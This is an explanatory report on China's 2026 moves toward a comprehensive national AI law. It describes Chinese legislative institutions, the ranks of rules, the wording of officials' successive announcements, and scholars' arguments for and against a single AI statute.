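# China's plan for a comprehensive national AI law (2026)

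## How national law is made in China

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through many separate rules and has no single national AI law. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, according to the English version in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Officials use the phrase for general legislation, which may or may not take the form of a comprehensive AI law, a single national statute with general rules for AI across sectors. Some Chinese scholars want such a statute, while others would rather keep adding targeted rules, each for one technology, service or problem. Much of their disagreement is about who may write which kind of rule in China and how much each kind can do.

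### The institutions

The National People's Congress (NPC)'s *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs lawmaking, places all legislation under Communist Party leadership. The Party's top leadership, or Party centre, approves the legislature's five-year list of bills and decides major legislative matters. If a major question arises while a bill is in progress, the legislature reports it to the Party centre and asks for instructions. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), describes this practice.

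China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), has about 2,950 delegates and meets once a year, while its Standing Committee typically meets every two months, according to *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC*, by the legal scholar Changhao Wei (2022). The Standing Committee has 175 members, according to the *FAQs* on NPC Observer, a website Wei founded. The full congress passes "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions. The Standing Committee passes nearly all other laws and would most likely handle an AI law.

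Two smaller bodies do much to steer the Standing Committee. The Council of Chairpersons, made up of 16 of the committee's 175 members, decides which bills reach the agenda. The Legislative Affairs Commission, a professional staff, drafts the legislative plans and sorts comments on bills. Wei and Hu (2018) point out in *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* that most of the commission's staff hold no elected office and work anonymously.

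The State Council runs the ministries, sends bills to the legislature and issues its own regulations. Between 2021 and 2025 it submitted 60 bills and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng said in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. The Ministry of Justice plans the government's legislative work and either drafts laws and regulations or organises the drafting, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). It also reviews administrative regulations drafted by other ministries before they go to the State Council.

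The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online AI services. It issues binding rules in its own name and helps draft higher-ranking ones. In 2026, for example, it is revising the State Council's measures on internet information services with the industry and public security ministries. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, drafts bills on economic subjects such as prices and public tenders. It also presents the yearly economic plan to the NPC on the State Council's behalf, most recently in its *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026).

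A five-year plan sets out the state's goals, major tasks and projects for the economy and society. Under the planning law, the State Council draws up the plan from the Party centre's proposals, and the full NPC approves it (Wei, *Law on National Development Plans*, 2026). The NPC approved both the law and the current plan, for 2026 to 2030, on the same day in March 2026 (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026).

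The Supreme People's Court may also submit bills, but it shapes the law mostly by issuing judicial interpretations, which are binding documents on how courts must apply the law in the cases before them. The NPC Standing Committee holds the power to interpret the statutes themselves, and its interpretations have the same force as the statutes.

### The ranks of rule

National rules below the constitution are ranked, and a lower-ranked rule may not contradict a higher-ranked one. The State Council can change or annul a ministry's rule that does. Penalties also depend on a rule's rank. The table follows the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), which covers the sanctions that agencies impose without a criminal trial.

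| Rank | Who issues it | New penalties possible at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Any, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Any that leave personal freedom intact: fines, confiscation, loss of a licence, closure |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency, such as the CAC | Warnings, notices of criticism and limited fines, and only where no law or administrative regulation yet covers the violation |
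| Technical standard | Standards authorities | None |

Only a law may define crimes and punishments, allow private property to be taken, or set the basic civil system (the ground rules of property, contract and liability). The legislature can authorise the State Council to regulate part of such a matter first, normally for no more than five years, and to ask for a law once the regulation has been tested in practice. The legislature cannot give this authorisation for crimes, detention or the judicial system.

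Departmental rules are much more limited, because a ministry may issue them only to carry out laws or the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. Without a basis in one of these, a rule may not reduce anyone's rights, add to their duties or expand the ministry's own powers. If a subject falls under several ministries, they must write a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. All departmental rules have equal rank, so when two of them conflict, the State Council decides which one applies.

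Ministries can create only small fines through departmental rules. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021) caps these fines at 100,000 yuan, or about US$14,000. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan where the violation does harm and concerns people's lives and health or financial safety. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval, and no such fine may exceed what laws or regulations already set for similar conduct. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见* (2024) also bars ministries from adding a fine where a law already punishes an act but provides no fine.

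A departmental rule can include a heavier sanction only if an existing law already provides for it. If a law allows regulators to suspend a business for a certain violation, for example, a ministry's rule may specify how suspension works in a new field, but only for the acts the law covers and within its range of penalties. The 2021 notice treats fines set by departmental rule as a stopgap. A ministry that needs a long-term fine with higher legal rank should ask for a law or an administrative regulation.

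Technical standards are at the bottom of the table because they have no penalties of their own. A regulator can punish a breach only if a law, regulation or rule makes it punishable. Standards set detailed specifications, such as file formats or test methods. China's Standardization Law divides them into mandatory standards and recommended ones, which firms may choose to adopt.

Today's AI rules are mostly departmental rules, and a law could carry penalties and create powers that the CAC cannot write for itself. This supports the case for a comprehensive AI law, but only partly, because an administrative regulation can also carry large fines and closure orders. Such a regulation binds every ministry, and the State Council can issue one without a vote in the legislature. A law is required only for crimes, detention, basic civil rights and the other reserved matters.

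A new AI law would override contrary departmental rules, but other existing statutes would remain in force with equal rank. When provisions from the same lawmaker conflict, the more specific one prevails over the general one, and the newer one prevails over the older one. These two principles can point to different results. For example, a general AI law from 2028 might contradict an older, more specific article in a data statute. If it is unclear which should apply, the NPC Standing Committee must decide.

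### Getting into a plan

A bill normally starts as an entry in a legislative plan. The Standing Committee has a five-year list of bills, separate from the five-year plan for the economy, and adds a legislative work plan each year. The Legislative Affairs Commission drafts both after collecting proposals from NPC deputies and others and studying whether each project is feasible. The Council of Chairpersons then approves them. The Ministry of Justice drafts a yearly legislative plan for the State Council and must fit it to the legislature's. Both yearly plans for 2026 came out on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026).

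The plans sort projects by how close they are to a vote. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan lists 15 bills already under review, then 19 due for a first review, then a long preparatory tier. The State Council's plan lists 14 bills to submit and 24 administrative regulations to make or revise, and names the body drafting each one. Its preparatory lists come after these.

A project in one of the numbered lists has a title, someone responsible for the text and a place in the queue. The revision of the Price Law, for example, is a numbered bill in the State Council's plan, with the NDRC and the market regulator as drafters, and is among the 19 bills for first review in the Standing Committee's plan. A subject in a plan's preface has none of this. Its inclusion signals the leadership's priorities to ministries and the public, but nobody has to deliver a text by any date. AI is in the preface of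 the State Council's plan but in neither of its numbered lists. In the Standing Committee's plan, it comes at the end of the preparatory tier, as a subject with no bill title, alongside taxation, support for farming and online abuse. For that tier, the plan calls on "the bodies concerned" to press on with research and drafting, and review depends on circumstances.

Still, the lists are an imperfect guide. The revision of the Lawyers Law is one of the State Council's 14 bills for 2026, but the Standing Committee has it only in the preparatory tier, so a listing in one plan does not guarantee a review that year. A bill's absence from one plan can also mislead. Aaron Wininger's China IP Law Update article noted that the State Council's plan omitted the Trademark Law, and Wei then pointed out that the Standing Committee's plan included it. The revision was already before the legislature, so the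 cabinet had nothing left to submit. Both plans also allow for unlisted projects that the Party centre wants, so a subject with no listed bill could move fast if senior enough leaders pushed for it.

### From draft to law

A ministry usually writes the first draft of a government bill. But the Legislation Law allows the legislature's own committees or staff to organise the drafting of a law of a "comprehensive or fundamental nature", which could well include a comprehensive AI law. The committees or staff may bring in outside experts or hand the work to a research institute.

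The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 shows how this works for a broad bill that involves many ministries. Officials recounted its drafting at a press conference, transcribed in the State Council Information Office's *国新办举行新闻发布会 介绍《中华人民共和国民营经济促进法》有关情况文字实录* (2025). The Ministry of Justice and the NDRC asked the Legislative Affairs Commission to lead a drafting group from 17 central bodies. The group met private companies and had legal research institutes hold expert reviews. After a Party plenum in 2024 called for the law by name, the group revised its draft to match the plenum's decisions and published it for comment. After the group revised the text again, a State Council meeting approved it, and the bill went to the Standing Committee in December 2024.

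The State Council, the Supreme People's Court, the NPC's special committees and any ten members of the Standing Committee may submit a bill. The sponsor must attach an explanation of why the law is necessary and feasible and how the drafters dealt with major disagreements. The Council of Chairpersons then places the bill on the agenda or sends it back for more work.

A bill normally goes through three readings in the NPC Standing Committee. At the first, the sponsor explains the bill to the full Standing Committee, and members discuss it in groups. Before the second, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which reviews every bill on the agenda, revises the text based on opinions from members and outsiders. At the second reading, it reports on the changes and the main open issues. At the third, members consider a further revised draft. After a Standing Committee meeting has discussed a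 bill, the public gets at least 30 days to comment on the draft, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise.

NPC Observer estimates that the three readings typically span six to fourteen months. The private economy bill took about four months, with readings in December, February and April and a second round of public comment between readings. Two readings are enough when the parties largely agree. One is enough for a narrow bill or a partial amendment with broad agreement, or in an emergency. Contested bills can take far longer. The Standing Committee reviewed the property law seven times before sending the draft to the full NPC, according to *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* by Wan (2026), the director of the NPC's library. The Council of Chairpersons may drop a bill if disagreement holds it up for two years.

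To pass, a law needs votes from a majority of all Standing Committee members, including those absent, or 88 votes if there are 175 members. The President then signs an order to promulgate the law and cannot veto it. The outcome is rarely in doubt by the time of the vote. The full NPC passed the 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law with 2,924 votes for, 12 against and 11 abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*. The main bargaining happens earlier, among ministries and in the drafting group, and outsiders see little of it until a draft is released for comment.

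Broad Chinese laws often set a framework and leave the details to later rules. Vice Minister of Justice Wang Zhenjiang defended this approach for the private economy law, arguing that practice changes quickly and that overly detailed provisions can constrain it. When a law requires an agency to write supporting rules, the agency must do so within one year of the law taking effect, unless the law sets another deadline. If the agency misses the deadline, it must explain why to the Standing Committee.

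## What officials announced in 2026

Between March and November 2026, Chinese officials announced work on AI legislation at least seven times, in reports, plans and press conferences. The wording ranged from "research" on legislation to speeding up an "AI Law". The table gives the key words of each statement in Chinese, with a close translation.

| Date | Speaker or document | Chinese wording | Close translation |
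|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Zhao Leji, report of the NPC Standing Committee | 加强……立法研究 | Strengthen research on legislation |
| 12 March | He Rong, Minister of Justice | 加快研究……立法 | Speed up research on legislation |
| 11 May | State Council's legislative plan | 加快推进……综合性立法 | Speed up progress on comprehensive legislation |
| 11 May | NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan | 抓紧开展调研和起草工作 | Press on with research and drafting |
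| 27 May | Wu Zeng, Vice Minister of Justice | 加快研究推进……综合性立法 | Speed up researching and advancing comprehensive legislation |
| 31 July | Jiang Yi, NDRC spokesman | 加快人工智能法的立法进程 | Speed up the legislative process for the AI Law |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, NDRC | 加快推进……基础性综合性立法 | Speed up progress on foundational, comprehensive legislation |

Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word for legislation, 立法, can mean either making laws or the laws themselves, and has no separate plural form. "Comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) could therefore be one statute, several statutes or a programme of work. The July wording is more specific, because 人工智能法 has the usual form of a statute's title.

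### Research in March

Zhao Leji, who chairs the NPC Standing Committee, made the first of these statements in the committee's annual report to the full congress, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026). The report lists 32 laws to write or revise in the year ahead. In one short sentence after that list, the committee promises more research on legislation "in AI and other fields".

An annex to the same report is a little more definite. At the 2025 session, NPC deputies filed five motions for an AI law, some under titles such as "AI management law". The annex lists this "AI Law" among 50 projects already in the Standing Committee's five-year list or a yearly plan. The title seems to come from the deputies' motions, though, so the entry shows that the committee had taken up the subject but gives little indication of what form a law would take.

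Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, commented on the report in the Chinese-language Global Times, 环球时报 (2026). Xu called AI legislation a new challenge for China and a hard problem worldwide, and said it had to balance regulation with safeguards.

Three days later, at the close of the NPC session, Justice Minister He Rong told reporters that the government would speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields this year, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Xinhua's English report also used the word "research" and gave the aim as encouraging innovation through a better legal framework while guarding against risks. The Justice Ministry plans the cabinet's legislative work, so at this point the two bodies that would handle a government bill were both talking about studying the subject.

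### Two plans in May

The State Council's plan of 11 May went further and left out the word "research". Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes the sentence in Chinese. In it, the State Council undertakes to speed up progress on comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. It also undertakes to speed up improvements to legislation on important uses of AI and on "common elements", the inputs that all AI uses, such as data and computing power.

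The English version in China IP Law Update uses "accelerated" in the first half of the sentence but says only that the other legislation "will be improved". The Chinese uses the same verb, 加快 (speed up), in both halves. The cabinet therefore gave targeted rules as much urgency as general legislation, at least on paper, so supporters of either approach can cite the sentence.

The NPC Standing Committee's plan, released the same day, is the only one of the seven statements that mentions drafting, but it does not name the bodies that will do it. The Council of Chairpersons approved the plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026, three weeks before its release.

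Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily in July that the two plans meant China was pressing on with "high-quality" AI legislation. This is a scholar's interpretation, and a fair one of the general direction, but neither plan commits anyone to a particular bill.

### The briefing of 27 May

The State Council Information Office, which runs press conferences for the government, held a series in 2026 on the start of the 15th Five-Year Plan. The briefing on 27 May was about advancing "law-based governance" in general, and AI took up a small part of it. At least four officials spoke:

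- Teng Jiguo, deputy secretary-general of the Party commission that oversees the police, prosecutors and courts
- Huang Wei, deputy director of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission
- Wu Zeng, Vice Minister of Justice
- Liu Guixiang, a senior judge on the adjudicatory committee of the Supreme People's Court

Teng promised more legislation in "key, emerging and foreign-related areas" and a better way to make rules quickly for urgent problems, according to Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026). Liu said the courts would refine their rules on AI and data property rights over the next five years.

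In GMT8 Press' account, *The 2026 legislative work plan, including the drafting of financial laws* (2026), Huang names all 34 numbered bills in the Standing Committee's plan, from the Financial Law to a law on Antarctica, and does not mention AI. Huang also said the committee had completed 58 of the 79 top-priority projects on its five-year list, or 73.4%.

Wu covered the government's side and divided the work for 2026 into four groups. The next table compares the projects Wu named with the State Council's plan. Wu's projects are listed as reported by the state broadcaster CCTV in an article carried by Huanqiu.

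| Group | What Wu named | Place in the State Council's plan |
|---|---|---|
| National market | A regulation on the unified national market | Numbered project |
| Science and technology | Comprehensive AI legislation and low-altitude economy legislation | AI in the preface only; an airspace regulation in preparation |
| Daily life | Regulations on water supply, drugs, housing safety, medical care and road transport | Water supply and drugs numbered; urban building safety and road transport in preparation |
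| Foreign-related law | Revisions of the Customs Law and of the regulation on overseas labour | Both numbered projects |

The technology group has no numbered projects, while every other group has at least one. For example, the plan names the Ministry of Justice and the NDRC as drafters of the market regulation. Wu put AI on the same list of priorities, but it was at a much earlier stage than most of the other items.

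The Chinese and English reports of Wu's remarks also differ. CCTV reported that the government would "speed up researching and advancing" (加快研究推进) the AI legislation. Xinhua reported in English that "comprehensive legislative work" on AI "will also be accelerated", without mentioning research. The regulatory news service MLex similarly reported in *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) that the ministry would "speed up legislation". A reader of the English reports could easily conclude that a bill was already on its way. The Chinese wording is also consistent with the ministry still deciding what the bill should contain, or whether there should be a single bill at all.

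Wu's wording was softer than that of the State Council's plan from sixteen days earlier, but a single verb is weak evidence, and nothing else suggests that the government had slowed down in between. CCTV's summary may also have shortened what Wu said. The Ministry of Justice had spoken of "research" in March as well, so the word may reflect how the ministry describes its own part of the job.

Vice Minister Wu also praised the government's use in recent years of "small, fast and flexible" (小快灵) rules to respond quickly to problems, such as a regulation on resupplying international cruise ships in port. Officials at the briefing evidently saw no conflict between such narrow rules and comprehensive legislation on AI.

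### Why AI stood beside drones

The low-altitude economy is the Chinese term for business that uses drones and other low-flying aircraft, such as delivery or air taxi services. Wu listed it with AI under promoting technological innovation and making China a leading power in science and technology. He Rong had paired the two in March and given the same reasons for both: encouraging innovation, guarding against risks and ensuring both development and security. The Ministry of Justice thus treated AI as one of two new industries that needed a legal framework to grow safely.

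China already has more legislation in place for low-altitude flight than for AI. The Standing Committee passed a revised Civil Aviation Law in December 2025 after three readings, according to the annex to its work report. The State Council also has a lower-ranking interim regulation on drone flights, which Wu counted among the government's achievements of 2021 to 2025. AI has no comparable general statute or administrative regulation.

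Minister He Rong said in March that the government would introduce a regulation on airspace management in 2026, according to Xinhua. But the State Council's plan, as translated by China IP Law Update, mentions it only among the regulations in preparation, not on the numbered list, and doesn't name a drafter.

Neither plan contains a "low-altitude economy law". Officials seem to use "low-altitude legislation" (低空经济立法) to mean a group of texts of different ranks, including a revised statute and several regulations. Wu used the same word, 立法, for both AI and the low-altitude economy in one sentence, and it clearly did not have to mean a single new statute. But Wu called only the AI legislation "comprehensive", which suggests general rules of some kind, though the State Council could also write those as an administrative regulation.

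### An "AI Law" by name

Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesman and head of its policy research office, was the first of these officials to speak of an "AI Law", at a press conference on 31 July. According to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026), Jiang said the commission would balance development and security and speed up the law's legislative process. Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

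The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that Jiang mentioned the law as part of improving the "key institutional framework" and offering an approach to AI governance with Chinese characteristics. He also called for closer monitoring of risks and for a response to AI's effects on jobs and the distribution of income. The rest of the press conference was mostly about the economy, including growth of over 30% in AI-related industries and plans for a national computing network.

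Jiang's words are the best evidence that at least part of the government has a single statute in mind, but that evidence is thin. Both newspapers reported them as one clause in a longer answer, without describing the law's contents, naming a drafter or giving a date. "AI Law" may be the working title of a real draft or a spokesman's shorthand for the comprehensive legislation in the May plan.

The NDRC's next statement left this unresolved. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, repeated the plan's wording with one word added, speaking of "foundational, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法), according to Caixin. The legislation would draw on China's experience of governing AI and establish the "four beams and eight pillars" of a system of AI laws and regulations. The phrase is a common Chinese metaphor for the main frame of a building.

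"Foundational" suggests a text that other rules rest on, which fits a statute better than a batch of separate regulations. The word also echoes the Legislation Law's provision for drafting by the legislature's own committees or staff. Wang may have been alluding to that provision or just stressing the law's importance. In the same answer, Wang promised faster work on rules for common elements and important uses, as well as safety standards and ethical guidelines for every stage of an AI system's life. The NDRC thus repeated both halves of the State Council's May sentence.

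The legislature's chairman and the Ministry of Justice made the cautious statements in spring, and the NDRC made the bolder ones in summer and autumn. The NDRC is responsible for economic development and has reason to show that it is giving a fast-growing industry clear rules. The steady shift from research to a named law across the seven statements may mean that the work has advanced since May, or only that the NDRC talks about it more confidently than the legislature and the ministry do.

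Ministry of Justice officials also continued to raise the subject. Yang Xiangbin, who heads the ministry's bureau for public legal services, called for progress on AI-related legislation at a conference on international commercial law, Beijing News reported on 2 November in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026). Yang was making a recommendation and did not announce a project.

### What is on paper

AI does not appear in the numbered lists of either 2026 plan, and neither plan's preparatory list names an AI bill. The State Council's preparatory list has 28 bills, including a telecommunications law and a law on cybercrime, and 49 regulations to write or revise, none with AI in its title. The Standing Committee's preparatory list names 22 bills, none of them an AI law.

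The State Council's plan leaves room for other projects. One of its closing categories covers legislation urgently needed to develop "new productive forces", the leadership's term for growth based on advanced technology. An AI bill would fit this category, but the category lists no titles, so it does not show that such a bill exists.

Xinhua's report on the May briefing describes the aims of the 15th Five-Year Plan as an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and a "healthy and well-regulated development ecosystem". This description does not include a promise of a comprehensive AI law. The government could pursue these general aims through such a law, but also through regulations, standards or subsidies.

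On 4 November, the day after Wang spoke, Caixin wrote that China still had no unified national law on AI. Neither the State Council nor the Standing Committee appears to have published a draft by early December, and the government does not seem to have announced an official bill title, a drafting body or a date for a first reading. Work may be under way that has not been made public. Several AI law drafts written by scholars circulate in China, including a proposal from Zhejiang University that Caixin covered in October, but they are not evidence of what the government's own text would contain.

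Lawmakers have meanwhile moved ahead on self-driving cars, an important use of AI. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law was a numbered bill in both May plans, with the Ministry of Public Security as drafter. He Rong presented it to the Standing Committee for a first review on 25 August, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026).

Under the bill, before a self-driving car may drive on public roads, it must pass a test of whether it can follow traffic rules, and its owner must register it. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the manufacturer or importer is penalized. The Ministry of Public Security would lead the drafting of detailed rules for these penalties. Manufacturers and importers must also ensure the car's safety on the road and the security of its networks and data, and they may not exaggerate what its self-driving functions can do. The bill also bars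 online platforms from using algorithms to push their workers into breaking traffic rules, which would cover delivery apps that set impossible deadlines.

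## The case for one comprehensive AI law

Supporters of a comprehensive AI law mostly want a general framework. It would set common definitions and principles, put one regulator in charge and divide responsibility among developers, service providers and users. Separate laws would still cover subjects such as self-driving cars and medical AI.

The fullest statement of this view is Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium of eight academics and researchers in a Beihang University journal. One contributor, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, thought a unified law would soon emerge because the State Council's plan for 2023 had listed a draft. But Zheng warned that no single law could solve every problem the industry faces. Even the Civil Code leaves much to other laws, and scholars had not yet agreed on the basic concepts of an AI law.

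### Who supports it

Most of the arguments for a comprehensive law come from legal scholars. The symposium's editors wrote that support for faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view. But two of the contributors, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, had a stake in the matter, because each was presenting a scholars' draft that their own institution had helped write.

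Some NPC deputies agree. Li Shiliang, a deputy who heads the Sichuan Lawyers Association, said a comprehensive AI law was necessary "in the long run", according to Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). A motion announced by the Standing Committee in June 2025 called for an AI law that would support innovation through state funding and favourable financial policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025). Among officials, the NDRC's Jiang Yi came closest to this position by speaking of an "AI Law".

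Company leaders complain about the present rules but often ask for something narrower than a comprehensive law. *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) reports that Zhong, of the appliance maker Midea, wanted changes to existing laws such as the Copyright Law to settle liability for AI-generated content.

Two experts whom Legal Daily interviewed in July 2026 are harder to assign to either side. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merges their answers into one English text, so only the Chinese original shows who said what. Zhi Zhenfeng wants China to legislate field by field first and pass a unified law once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the present rules work in practice. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years do not include the unified law, so for now Zhi is closer to the supporters of targeted rules.

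The other expert, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, wants legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework. One part would identify the values and interests that everyone in the industry must take seriously, and the other would set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. Supporters of a comprehensive law want much the same thing, but Dai did not say the framework had to be a single statute.

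### Rules that rank too low

Zhou argues that China's existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can cover and how regulators can enforce them. Most are departmental rules, so an agency that discovers a new danger may be unable to create the duty or penalty needed to address it.

Copyright in training data is a good example. Some books in China now carry a notice forbidding anyone to train AI on them. The interim measures on generative AI, which seven agencies issued in 2023, prohibit companies from infringing intellectual property when they train models. But Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that a court can use these measures only to explain what care a company should have taken, not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether someone infringed it. The Copyright Law could provide that basis, but it has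 no article on training AI.

Zeng's own remedy is to revise the Copyright Law and have the courts issue interpretations and guiding cases. The legislature similarly dealt with part of AI security in 2025 by taking up an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, with new provisions on the safe and sound development of AI (Xinhua, *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development*, 2025). Zhi told Legal Daily that these provisions already give a solid legal basis for making AI trustworthy and controllable.

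Still, Zhi would also like the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to move to a higher legal rank eventually. The argument from rank is a strong reason to put some AI rules into law, but a much weaker reason to put them all into one law, since amending several existing statutes would give them the same force.

### Several regulators for one product

Chinese writers describe a job split among too many authorities as "nine dragons controlling the water" (九龙治水), and Zhou applies the phrase to AI. Since no ministry can overrule another, a company may have to satisfy several of them for a single product.

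Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, said in the 2024 symposium that companies widely reported confusion about how the assessment of large models related to the ethics review of science and technology projects. They also reported that the two partly overlapped. Similar complaints were still current in October 2026. Scholars told Caixin, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), that Zhejiang University's draft law responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures to complete in advance and heavy burdens on smaller firms.

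Zhou proposes a statute that names one competent authority for AI. This authority would write rules, organise the drafting of standards, and arrange monitoring, assessments and audits. Cheng also wants a unified system of assessment and review, but would leave room in the law for later reform of the institutions.

Much of this could happen without a new law. Seven agencies agreed on the generative AI measures, and the State Council could tell two ministries to accept a single assessment. Duplicate review is therefore the problem that better coordination would most clearly solve. A statute would make the arrangement harder to undo, but naming a lead regulator would not alone end the overlap, because the health ministry would presumably still want to examine medical AI.

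### Who pays for harm

An AI product can involve a data supplier, a model developer, a company that builds a service on the model, a platform that distributes the results and a user. Cheng argues that current legislation tends to put responsibility on the service provider, who often has little control over the technology. Investors and developers then hold back because they cannot predict what an accident would cost them.

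In August 2025 prosecutors in Shanghai's Xuhui district found that a company's model would produce pictures of soldiers smoking, with tattoos or in revealing clothes if users asked for them. The case raised the question of whether the company was responsible or only the users. Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Procuratorate Daily that developers play a substantial part in creating such content because they choose the training data, design the model and filter its output. Pan argued that they therefore cannot simply rely on the older "safe harbour" rule, which protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

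Those who want the law to settle liability disagree about how. Li Shiliang thinks China needs to hold AI developers and those who control AI more strictly accountable. Cheng would exempt open-source models from liability and give companies a safe harbour if they remove harmful content after a complaint. Lawmakers would have to choose between these positions, which could slow the bill down.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. Cheng Zijiao's Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) describes the guidance as filling a gap while China has no AI law. Under the guidance, a party's liability should match its control over the technology and its duty of care. A provider does not have to check every output in advance, but it must act once a rights holder reports an infringement. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University,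 explained in CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026) that a company is liable only if it is at fault.

Lawmakers would need a statute to adopt a different principle, such as compensation without fault for dangerous systems, because only a law can set the basic civil system. They could put this in the Civil Code, but the advantage of a comprehensive law is that it can connect liability to safety duties. Zhang, for example, wants developers, providers and users who comply with the law to receive some exemption from administrative and criminal liability. Court guidance or ministry rules could not create such an exemption.

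### Rules that last long enough to invest

A company that spends years developing a product wants to know that it will still be legal to sell. Zheng argues that an AI law should first make the rules clear and predictable and draw red lines. Zhou adds that vague risk categories would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. A statute should be more dependable than "interim" measures, partly because the legislature is slower to change it.

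Self-driving cars are a popular example. Jiang Haoran, chairman of the company Hengyin Financial Technology and a national political adviser, told China Electronics News (2026) that highly automated driving was close to commercial use but held back partly by outdated law and unclear limits on large-scale commercial use. He wanted faster revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and its implementing regulation to give self-driving systems a suitable legal status nationwide. That revision reached the Standing Committee in August 2026, but no AI bill has.

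The supporters' own plans also weaken this argument. Cheng thinks an AI law should be "coarse rather than fine", with general principles that later laws fill in. This would help the law last, but a carmaker could not learn from general principles which tests its vehicle must pass. Companies that build general-purpose models probably have the most to gain, since no single sector's law covers everything their products do.

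A comprehensive law could also make the wrong rules permanent. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) argues that the broader effects of many new things become visible only after perhaps ten years. A law that is hard to change gives companies certainty, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct.

### Different rules in different places

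Chinese cities and provinces have begun to write their own AI rules. Shenzhen passed the country's first local regulation on self-driving cars, and Shanghai wrote separate rules for driverless vehicles in its Pudong district. A company that operates in both places has to follow both sets of rules. As more places legislate, doing business across the country could become more expensive.

Supporters of a comprehensive law are fairly comfortable with local AI laws. Zheng wants a national law to collect what has worked locally and give it higher legal rank. Zhou would create special AI zones where cities have more freedom to govern AI, as long as the national legal system stays consistent. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) also treats local AI laws as useful trials that prepare for later safety rules.

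China also has a way to correct local rules that go too far. Localities must file their regulations with the NPC Standing Committee, whose staff can review them. In 2025 the committee received 888 regulations from provinces and 1,088 from cities and autonomous prefectures, on all subjects, according to the Legislative Affairs Commission's *关于2025年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025).

But this review works best when reviewers can compare a local regulation with a higher-ranking rule. Where no national rule covers an issue, two cities can adopt different rules without either one breaking national law. Better coordination would not fully solve this problem, so the problem is a reason to have general national rules on AI. The State Council could issue them as a regulation rather than a law, though, because local regulations may not contradict State Council regulations either.

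### A model to offer abroad

Zhang argues that countries compete over AI through the quality of their laws as well as their technology, and calls this "rule-of-law soft power". In 2024 she pointed to the EU's newly passed AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles from October 2023. The EU had a statute that other governments could study and copy, while China had principles and departmental rules.

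Dai told Legal Daily that a complete and mature set of laws was an important basis for China's international credibility. A lawyer surnamed Zhang, whom Cao interviewed, said legislation should counter "foreign containment" and establish China's own principles, so that Chinese companies could expand abroad and China could help write international rules. Zhang preferred to handle urgent domestic problems by interpreting current laws, issuing guidance and running pilot programmes.

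On 6 November 2026, the NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Supporters of a comprehensive AI law could argue that China now has a forum in which to promote its approach and needs a law to present there.

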